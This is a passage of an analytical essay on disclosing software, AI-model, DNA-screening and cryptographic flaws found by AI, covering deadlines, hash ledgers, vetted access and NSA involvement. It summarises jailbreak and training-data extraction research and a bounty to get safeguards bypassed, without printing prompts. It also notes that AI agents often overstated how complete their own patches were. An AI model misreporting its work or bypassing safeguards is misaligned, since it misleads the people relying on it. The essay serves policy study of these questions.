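Here *C* is the cost of writing the patch, which rises when the vendor hurries, and *L* is what customers lose to attacks. The vendor bears only a share *λ* of those losses, for example through lost sales, so it patches later than would be best for everyone. A shorter deadline makes delay more expensive for the vendor. Arora and colleagues also found that giving the vendor more time doesn't always produce a better patch.

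A made-up example shows how a deadline can help or backfire. Suppose patching a flaw in *τ* days costs $3.6 million divided by *τ*, so halving the time doubles the cost. Customers lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $20,000 a day once it is public but unpatched. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses.

| Deadline | Vendor patches on | Cost of patch | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
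| None | Day 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Day 10 | Day 27 | $133,000 | $350,000 | $483,000 |

The 60-day deadline is the best one here. The 10-day deadline is worse than none, because the vendor misses it and attackers then have 17 days to exploit a flaw that is public but unpatched.

If other people's AI models start finding the same undisclosed flaws, customers might lose $4,000 a day before publication instead of $1,000, and the best deadline would fall from 60 days to 30. But a vendor that bears only 1% of the losses would not patch until about day 134, even with a 30-day deadline. Volunteers who give their software away may bear a similarly small share, though many of them care about their users for other reasons. Faster rediscovery therefore favors shorter deadlines, but these do the most harm where the people writing the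 patches have the least time and money.

### The procedure that worked for small numbers

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made the 90-day deadline familiar. Under its *90+30 policy*, used from 2021 until November 2026, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it did, the team waited until 30 days after the patch to publish the details, so that users had time to install it. A patch on day 83, for example, meant publication on day 113. If there was no patch by day 90, the team normally published anyway, though it could grant 14 more days to a vendor that was nearly ready.

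The procedure assumes that each vendor gets few enough reports to check and fix them all. It also assumes that nobody else will find a reported flaw within three months, and that attackers won't work it out from the patch within the next 30 days.

These assumptions held up well for years. Vendors fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws Project Zero reported by the deadline, according to its figures (2019, updated to July 2025). Large vendors can still keep up where anyone has measured it. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on AI and software flaws, reports that Google took a median of 50 days to fix Chrome flaws reported by outsiders from 2020 to 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Flaws whose reports named an AI system as the finder took 16 to 26 days.

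Bulk reports to outside maintainers do much worse. Only 5% to 26% led to a fix, and *SoK* notes that this was true before language models existed. In a mailing-list message quoted by Walton (2026), the open-source developer Jeremy Stanley described "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using AI.

### What happened to 5,087 reports

Anthropic uses its Claude models to search for flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the results, and the figures below are from 2 November 2026.

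| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without outside review | 3,225 |
| Total reported, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

*PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) cites earlier studies to argue that researchers should measure delivery, acknowledgement, acceptance and repair separately. Anthropic's figures support this, because maintainers had replied to 71% of the reports but patched only 629 of the 5,087 disclosed flaws, or about 12%.

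The 12% figure makes things look worse than they are. Many of the reports were only a few months old, and some of the unreviewed ones may be false alarms. Comparing it with Project Zero's 95.5% is also unfair, because Project Zero's reports often go to large companies with paid security teams. Earlier bulk reports had rates between 5% and 26%, so the low rate is probably due more to sending large numbers of reports to busy maintainers than to who or what found the flaws.

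Checking is a bottleneck too. The outside firms had confirmed over 4,000 more flaws than had gone to maintainers after review. The maintainers already knew about some of those, but Anthropic says many others were waiting because nobody had time to report them. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck looked at the same figures in mid-2026, counted 1,596 reports from 23,019 possible flaws, and estimated that the rest would take about 2.4 years at that pace. By November, Anthropic had sent about 3,500 more reports, but Claude had found about 15,000 more possible flaws.

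### Anthropic moves to 30 days

Two weeks after that count, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's 90-day deadline to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. The new deadlines apply to reports sent from 1 January 2027. Anthropic's reasons are that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to turn up in another model's search, and that models can now help write the fix. The company says it is already seeing more rediscovery, but gives no figures.

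The full policy, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, contains many exceptions. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days, which can be extended by seven more. Anthropic can allow longer for flaws that are unusually hard to fix, or for a pattern that affects many projects. It also promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports.

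Pacing reports protects maintainers, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument about rediscovery. The deadline starts when Anthropic sends the report, not when Claude finds the flaw, so the 30-day limit doesn't cover time in the queue. If other people's models are likely to find the same flaw soon, a confirmed flaw waiting in the queue is as dangerous as one that a maintainer has known about for a month.

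Garrity's main complaint was that nobody could tell when Anthropic would publish. In the old policy, Anthropic promised details after 90 days or when a patch came out, "whichever comes first", but elsewhere it promised to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing "full technical details." The new policy has the same two sentences with smaller numbers. They are consistent if Anthropic means to give defenders a summary first and the technical details later, but it doesn't say what the summary would contain.

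Garrity also found that ten flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic disclosing them, with 168 more about to reach it, and asked whether the company would keep its promise. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue for disclosure and gave their maintainers another 30 days. This may have been safer for users, but maintainers who expect extensions have less reason to fix flaws on time.

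### Proving a discovery without explaining it

Anthropic uses a public ledger to commit to a finding before revealing it. It first writes up each flaw in a fixed format, with the project's name, the flaw's location, a description and the steps to reproduce it (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). A standard formula called SHA-3-512 then turns this document into a 128-character string called a hash. Changing one letter of the document gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the hash.

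At first the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Once the maintainer has the report, it also shows the flaw's severity and the date of discovery. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic names the project and usually publishes the original document. Anyone can then hash the document the same way and check that the result matches. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries.

A match proves that Anthropic had written that exact document by the time the hash appeared online. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real or that Anthropic reported it promptly. The commitment dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash went online, so an outsider needs an old copy of the page to check a date.

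The ledger removes one reason to publish early. Thorp could have printed a hash of his method in a newspaper and proved later that he was first, without teaching anyone to count cards in the meantime.

Project Zero reveals more at this stage. Since July 2025, the team has named the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). Schneier had "mixed feelings" about this in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025). Naming the product puts pressure on the vendor, which a hash doesn't do, but it also shows attackers where to search. That hint matters little for a famous product that many people are already searching, but it could be all that an attacker with a capable AI model needs to find the flaw in an obscure one.

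### Google, OpenAI and the law

Project Zero replaced its 90+30 policy on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that the team will now publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. The team was finding several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and could no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each one was fixed.

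The new rule rewards vendors for patching quickly. A vendor that patches on day 47 now has 43 days before the details come out, instead of 30, while one that patches on day 83 has seven. Project Zero is shortening the deadline gradually because vendors warned that a sudden change would leave flaws public and unpatched, and that some vendors might stop trying to meet a deadline they were sure to miss. The 10-day deadline in the example above has the same problem.

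Anthropic gives less time for severe flaws, but Project Zero deliberately ignores severity. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw does, not how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but the expected harm from a delay depends on both, so Anthropic's distinction also makes sense if it takes little effort to apply.

OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for disclosure. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) says that it will usually publish only with the vendor's consent, with exceptions for cases such as when attackers are using the flaw or the vendor fails to act. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) gives the reason: OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix. Anthropic and Google also expected many more bugs but drew the opposite conclusion, over a year later and with much more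 evidence that different searches find the same flaws. OpenAI's policy gives overworked maintainers more time, but it puts little pressure on a company that could patch quickly but would rather not.

| Finder | Default deadline | Effect of a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for severe flaws, 45 for others | Full details usually wait another 30 days |
| Project Zero | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 | None |
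| OpenAI | None | None stated, since publication usually depends on the vendor's consent |

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act regulates manufacturers, not finders. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, manufacturers have had to report a flaw within 24 hours if attackers are actively using it since 11 September 2026. They must provide more information within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. The reports go to government response teams and ENISA, not to the public. The 24-hour duty doesn't apply to most flaws that machines find in bulk, because nobody has exploited them yet.

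China's rules go further. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes rules in force since 2021 that require vendors to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, whether or not attackers have exploited them. Researchers may not publish details before a fix is available, or share them with foreign organisations other than the vendor. A vendor that never releases a fix can therefore stop a researcher from publishing indefinitely, which is what supporters of full disclosure worry about.

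### When the patch doesn't work

Many disclosure rules treat a patch as the sign that it is safe to start publishing. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested how well patches written by AI agents withstand attack. Four of their five practice environments contained flaws they had investigated, including some that still had no public patch, and the fifth was a variant they had built. In each round, a defending agent tried to repair the software, then an attacking agent read the repair and tried to get past it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code.

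The attacker also won if the repair broke the software or didn't compile, so that result doesn't mean attackers got past 115 working patches. The rounds weren't independent either, because the same agents continued from one round to the next. Heldt and colleagues checked only five rounds in detail. In one of these, the repair stopped the original exploit, but the attacker then read the repair and found another way in.

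A second measurement better shows how often this happens. In 92 of 524 testing periods (18%) in which the defender had already stopped the first exploit, at least one other exploit still worked. Some of the repairs were unfinished, so the rate for final patches could be lower. The study didn't test patches that people had written or reviewed. AI agents are also poor judges of their own repairs. In the private environments, the researchers could score 12 of the repairs that agents called complete, and nine of them got less than full marks.

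If even a small share of patches fail, as KataGo's retraining did, a rule that starts a countdown when the patch appears will sometimes lead to publication of the details while the flaw can still be exploited. Project Zero's fixed deadline avoids the need to judge whether a patch works, but the details come out even when the patch has failed.

A finder could improve on both rules by attacking the patch before the details come out. The finder already has a model that found the flaw, so this should take little work compared with the original search. If the model gets past the patch, the finder can report the new exploit privately and hold back the working attack code for a fixed extra period. The period has to be fixed because testing can't show that a patch is perfect, and a vendor could otherwise delay publication forever by issuing a series of bad ones.

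### Does an easy lesson deserve a longer delay?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't base their disclosure deadlines on how easily a person could learn the exploit. But the benefit of keeping an explanation secret depends directly on how many people it would turn into attackers.

In the earlier model of exposure, an explanation raised the number of capable attackers from 100 to 5,000, and a 60-day delay avoided about 159,000 attacker-days per target. If the exploit is fragile, needs exact timing and works on only one version of the software, the explanation might raise the number to just 500, and the same delay would avoid about 13,000 attacker-days per target. Waiting may harm defenders about equally in both cases, so the explanation of the exploit that is easier to teach should be delayed longer.

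The advantage shrinks if the flaw is easy to find again, because more people can then attack without the explanation. A finder can roughly estimate how likely that is by checking how often its own searches turn up the same flaw. Anthropic's November totals fell partly because many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings.

A general explanation is also more useful to defenders, who can look for the same mistake in their own software. This is the best argument against a long delay. The finder can provide much of that benefit during the delay by telling other affected maintainers privately, though each extra person who knows makes a leak more likely.

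The patch for a teachable flaw is more urgent than most, because a leak would let so many people use the flaw. The vendor should therefore get a shorter deadline for the patch, and the public should get the explanation later than usual.

Judging teachability for thousands of flaws would create the kind of case-by-case work that Project Zero has just abandoned. Finders would probably also judge it badly, as the Go attacks suggest. One default deadline makes more sense, with a rare exception for explanations that are obviously short, general and hard to rediscover. An extra 30 days would give many owners time to patch without letting the finder keep the flaw secret for long.

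### Publishing the remedy before the lesson

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers can favour defenders by releasing protective tools and advice first. For a software flaw, the finder could start by publishing a hash, which reveals nothing about the flaw. When the patch is ready, the vendor would publish it with a list of affected versions, a way to check whether a system is at risk, and signs of an attack. The explanation of the flaw would come later, and working attack code last, if at all. Owners can install the patch without understanding the flaw, so most lose little by waiting for the explanation.

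A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, and even advice to switch off a feature shows attackers which feature to study. Silvanovich thinks attackers now learn flaws from patches so quickly that waiting to publish details after a patch creates "a false sense of secrecy", which is why Project Zero dropped its 30-day wait. *SoK* did not find that the time from disclosure to attack had noticeably shortened, but it relied on the US government's catalogue, whose dates don't reliably show when attacks began.

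Anthropic's decision to keep a 30-day wait between releasing a patch and explaining the flaw is still reasonable for teachable flaws, because some people can't work out an attack from the patch alone. Suppose 3,000 people can turn the patch into an attack with AI's help, and 5,000 could attack after reading an explanation. Waiting 30 days then lowers exposure by about 20% if owners patch half of the remaining systems every 30 days, and by about 9% if patching half takes 87 days. These gains are modest and disappear once nearly every attacker has a tool that can read patches.

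Finders can also tell some groups about flaws before others. Tech Brew's *the mythos black box opens* reports that, in Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. At first, confidentiality agreements that the partners had asked for limited what they could tell others. This left out companies outside the programme that ran the same software. Anthropic later relaxed the agreements, though The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that partners must still follow the usual disclosure rules.

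Staged disclosure fails if nobody has time to write the patch. On 25 June 2026 the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a shared security response team for important open-source projects, with about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *Policy Pulse*, it gives those projects a single standard disclosure process. Having more people to check reports and write fixes would help get the remaining flaws on Anthropic's list patched more than changing the deadline again would.

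## What should be disclosed when a flaw cannot simply be patched?

The usual disclosure deadline suits a product with one owner, who can write a complete fix and get it to users by a known date. Some flaws that machines find don't meet these conditions, so there may never be a date after which publishing the details is safe. A developer can retrain an AI model, but a new version of the attack may still work, as happened with KataGo. Nobody owns the mathematics behind encryption, so nobody can issue a patch for it. When many companies run the same safeguard, each has to repair its own copy.

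Someone who finds a flaw that can't simply be patched can still publish everything, publish only the remedy, show the details to vetted people, or keep quiet. People who found flaws in AI models, in the screening of DNA orders and in cryptography have tried several combinations of these.

### A flaw in a trained model

In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a way to get ChatGPT to print passages it had memorised from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on 28 November, after the 90 days usually allowed for a software flaw. They also explained why this practice fits language models badly. OpenAI could easily block their particular prompt, which would stop one exploit, but the vulnerability would remain because the model would still contain the memorised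 text. Training a large model again from scratch takes longer than 90 days.

Flaws in AI models also tend to affect several companies at once, because developers train similar models on similar data. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argued that flaw reporting for AI lagged far behind that for software security. They proposed a standard report form, so that developers can reproduce the problem. They also called for programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith, and for shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone it affects. Without that infrastructure, a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models has to find a contact at each company and accept its terms.

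The terms of a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, affect what a researcher may publish. OpenAI's general bug bounty excluded jailbreaks when it opened in April 2023. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first invited researcher who could use a single jailbreak to get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings.

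That secrecy is reasonable, since anyone can paste a working jailbreak. But such an agreement can also stop a researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same flaw, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the flaws it paid to learn about. Anthropic was more open in February 2025, when it let the public attack a demonstration of its safeguards for a week. It reported that 339 people took part and four got through every level, and described their general approaches without printing the successful prompts. Other developers could learn which defences were weak, but an unskilled attacker would have found little to copy.

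Companies have also told each other about flaws directly. In 2024 Anthropic found a jailbreak that worked on its own and competitors' models. It briefed other developers privately, then published the method in *Many-shot jailbreaking*, hoping that more people would work on a fix. It justified publication partly by arguing that models were not yet capable of catastrophic harm, an argument that is weaker in late 2026. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities. This helps with flaws that members have in common, but it doesn't help developers outside the group.

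Flaws are even harder to handle in models that anyone can download. The developer can release a better version but can't make people delete the old one, so a jailbreak for the old version works as long as someone keeps a copy. A finder who waits until nobody can use the exploit will never publish. The finder can instead give developers a fixed period to respond, then publish the kind of flaw, the models affected and the success rates. The text of the jailbreak adds little for most defenders, so the finder can share it privately with people who need to test a fix.

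### The gap in DNA screening

Many companies that make DNA to order use software to check each order for dangerous material. In October 2023 a team led by Microsoft researchers began testing whether AI tools for designing proteins could help a dangerous order get past this software. The team found that the tools sometimes could. It did all the work on computers and did not make any of the proteins.

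The team copied how computer security teams handle a zero-day. They alerted the developers of the screening software, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (an industry group) and US government agencies, and worked with the developers on a fix. They first published the results in a preprint in December 2024, about 14 months after the project began. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

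The wait was several times longer than a 90-day deadline, and the repair was still incomplete. After the updates, the software caught an average of 97% of the test cases the team considered most likely to be dangerous. That figure rests on computer predictions of which designs would work, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The updates also work only on orders sent to companies that install them, and some companies don't screen orders at all.

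A complete fix might never have come, so the team disclosed the problem, the general findings and the improvement, but withheld some of the data and code. They gave these to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, which decides who may see them. Applicants must state their identity, employer and purpose, and an expert committee reviews each request. Those who get access sign an agreement on how they will use and protect the material. More hazardous files have stricter conditions.

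Unlike a simple promise of secrecy, this arrangement lets IBBIS release material that is no longer dangerous and lets another trusted organisation take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work, which makes the arrangement more durable. The company that found the flaw is still funding the organisation that controls access to the material, but a one-time endowment gives Microsoft less influence than a yearly grant that it could stop.

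Keeping the general problem secret would have helped only for a limited time, because the design tools were already freely available and other people could have had the same idea. The withheld material would save an attacker some work, but anyone planning to misuse an order would also need laboratory skills that the files don't provide. The data are much more useful to developers of screening software, who can test their products on them. Vetted access makes most sense when, as here, the people who need the details are few and easy to identify.

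### Three ways to disclose a cryptographic weakness

Encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard to reverse. If someone finds a faster way to reverse one, every program that uses the method becomes weaker, however well it was written. The remedy is to move to a method based on different mathematics. US officials were already urging a move to new methods, called post-quantum cryptography, because a large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break much of today's encryption.

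In 2026 Anthropic handled cryptographic findings differently depending on what they threatened. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish them without putting anyone at immediate risk.

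Publication also let outsiders check the results, though the HAWK result was much easier to check than the AES one. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the method. Anthropic could therefore share the code and let anyone test whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result speeds up an attack that is still too slow to run, so it can't be demonstrated. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

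On 30 November Anthropic published theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms. Disclosure was more delicate in this case because organisations were already preparing to use the algorithms. But the attack needs a quantum computer that doesn't exist, and the cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, described the resources it would require as astronomical. Since nobody could carry out the attack, open publication gave cryptographers years to respond.

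A separate finding did affect systems in use, and this time Anthropic withheld the details. It became public on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries about some current cryptography. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

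### A remedy without an explanation

The December announcements told people what to do but not how urgent it was. Organisations had reasons to switch to post-quantum methods anyway, so most could start without knowing what the flaw was. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the deadline for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. But a hospital or a bank with a limited budget has to decide what to postpone, and it can't do that well without knowing which of its systems are at risk.

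People filled in the missing details themselves. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes rumours that common forms of encryption were completely broken and that banks had days or weeks left. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge the threat, and that a US official felt he had to tell people not to hoard food. Some of the confusion arose because Anthropic's November papers appeared two days before the announcement about the other weaknesses, and many readers thought they were the same thing.

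A few people outside the two companies did get a briefing. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who confirmed a briefing and added, "No, we can’t give you all the details yet." Prince advised assuming that the problem involved anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two families of cryptographic methods. His advice was useful to defenders. It also showed attackers where to look, but they would probably have started there anyway because these methods protect so much of the internet.

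Britain's National Cyber Security Centre came closest to confirming the discovery independently. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. But the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms. The public therefore has to rely on two companies and two closely allied governments. They are probably right that a weakness exists, since announcing a false one would embarrass all of them. But nobody outside can check their more important claim, that there is no immediate danger.

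Changing the encryption also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. If a medical record from 2020 stays sensitive for 50 years, publishing a practical attack could still do harm in 2070, even if every computer has moved to the new methods by 2030.

### Should the research stop too?

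Pausing research is different from withholding the details of what it finds. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Its two anonymous sources said that Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings.

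The details are disputed. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The companies' joint statement announced no pause. On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026), and described its work with the companies as protecting them from foreign spies.

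The argument for a pause is sensible. According to VandeHei, the companies told the government that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. If the companies stop before developing an attack, no one can steal it from them. If they are well ahead of everyone else, stopping also gives defenders time to replace the old encryption methods before an attack exists.

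Goldwasser accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, particularly when defenders need time to respond. But she argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so a pause may only let an adversary find the next weakness first. Cryptographers also trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed. If they stop trying, they lose the evidence that the remaining methods are safe, including the new ones everyone is being told to adopt. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

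The case for a pause depends mainly on how far behind the competitors are. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has already used up about two thirds of the lead. But the 90 days refers to the models' general ability, and a country could be closer or further behind in cryptography. A short pause to secure the findings against theft is easier to defend than an open-ended one, because after a few months the chance that someone else has caught up may be greater than the chance of a theft.

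### What each option gives to whom

How much to disclose depends on how much each option helps defenders and attackers, and on whether others can check the finder's claims.

| Option | What defenders get | What weak attackers learn | Who can check the claim | Effect on rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The remedy, the reasons for it and a way to test it | The whole method, if they can carry it out | Anyone with the expertise | Nobody needs to search |
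| Remedy only | A fix, but little idea of how urgent it is | That a flaw exists, and perhaps where | Only the finder and those it has told | The hint may speed up other searches |
| Vetted access | Full details for a few, the remedy for the rest | Little, unless someone leaks | The people admitted | Similar to remedy only, with more chances of a leak |
| Silence | Nothing, unless the finder can repair the flaw alone | Nothing | Nobody | Other searches continue, and defenders get no warning |

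Weak attackers matter most for jailbreaks, because using one can require no more than copying text. They matter less in the cryptographic case, at least for now. If the attack needs an enormous amount of computing power, reading about it won't help a lone criminal much, and the main beneficiary would be a government that can afford the computers. This could change if someone finds a version that needs less computing power or sells the attack as a service. Teachability is therefore a good reason to withhold a jailbreak's text, but a poor explanation for the secrecy around the December findings.

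However a weakness is kept secret, someone else may find it. If the chance of that is the same each month, *p*, the weakness stays secret for *n* months with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table uses made-up values of *p* to compare an organisation that replaces its encryption in seven months, roughly as Anthropic and OpenAI plan to, with one that takes three years.

| Monthly chance of rediscovery | Still secret after 7 months | Still secret after 36 months |
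|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 48% |
| 10% | 48% | 2% |

At 2% a month, secrecy protects a fast organisation well and gives a slow one about an even chance. At 10%, secrecy gives the slow organisation almost no protection, and anything that makes people replace their encryption sooner helps more than hiding the details.

It is hard to say which rate is more accurate. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that rediscovery is quite likely for anyone with a comparable model. But the joint statement doesn't make clear whether they found the same weaknesses, and very few organisations have models as strong as the unreleased ones they used. The discovery dates would help outsiders estimate the rate, but the companies have withheld those too, perhaps because they worry the dates would reveal how quickly their models work. Even knowing whether the two discoveries were weeks or months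 apart would help other organisations plan.

Silence is hardest to justify once a remedy exists. The finder may be right to stay silent briefly while checking the result and telling the people who can respond. After that, silence leaves defenders exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently, and the defenders won't know they should hurry.

### Who decides who gets to know?

The main objection to vetted access is that it gives power to whoever controls the list. People on the list learn which systems are weak and can protect themselves first, while a small company or a poor country has to trust them. Cryptographers who aren't on the list can't check the claim for mistakes or suggest a better remedy.

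The NSA's role makes this objection stronger. The agency protects American systems, but it also breaks codes to gather intelligence, so it can gain from a weakness that foreigners don't know about. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own research if the government classified it. In *Encryption isn't broken. The way AI labs handled it is*, Vegter (2026) considers the NSA's attempt to control cryptography research a bigger worry than the weaknesses themselves. VandeHei, who is broadly sympathetic to the government's approach, compares its unannounced scrutiny of new models to "a secret regulatory regime."

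A precedent from the 1970s supports both sides. IBM designed the encryption method that became the US Data Encryption Standard. Its researchers knew in 1974 of a powerful new kind of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and built the method to resist it. Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, later explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM, after talking to the NSA, kept the reasons for its design choices secret because they would have revealed the attack. The technique stayed secret until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the same kind of attack around 1990.

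The remedy made users of the standard safer. But outsiders spent years suspecting that the unexplained parts of the design hid a back door, and cryptographers elsewhere published ciphers that the attack could break, because nobody had warned them. Sixteen years is also a poor guide to how long such a secret would last now, because thousands of AI agents could help with a search that Biham and Shamir did without them.

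Defenders of restricted access can reasonably reply that full publication also gives power to whoever can use the attack fastest, which in cryptography may be a hostile government rather than a small company. Someone also has to decide who gets access, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking. An elected government at least answers to voters, while an AI company answers mainly to its owners. But voters can't judge a decision they never hear about, and people in other countries, who use the same encryption, have no vote.

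Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, doubts that restrictions would work. He told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans couldn't, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." This is a strong argument against permanent secrecy and banning research. It is weaker against a delay of a few months, which requires only a temporary lead.

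Much of the objection is to the choice of gatekeeper, which can be changed. Microsoft's researchers let an outside body control access to the DNA-screening data, rather than keeping control themselves or giving it to an agency that might want to use the data. A similar body for cryptography could include experts from several countries, including some who have no contract with the finder. It could publish how many requests it refuses and why, and let rejected applicants appeal. It could also set dates for reviewing the secrecy, even when nobody can set a date for ending it, and require those who want to keep the details hidden to justify it at each review.

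Outsiders can check some claims about an attack without learning the method. If the attack works in practice, an independent expert can create a new key and ask the finder to break it. That test isn't possible if, as VandeHei reports, nobody has yet cracked any encryption. A zero-knowledge proof, which Goldwasser helped invent in the 1980s, can in principle convince others that a statement is true without revealing why. It could cover an attack too slow to run, but an expert would still have to check that the finder had proved the right statement, and the proof might be difficult to produce. It would be simpler to ask five or six independent cryptographers to examine the work in confidence and tell the public whether the claim of no immediate danger is sound.
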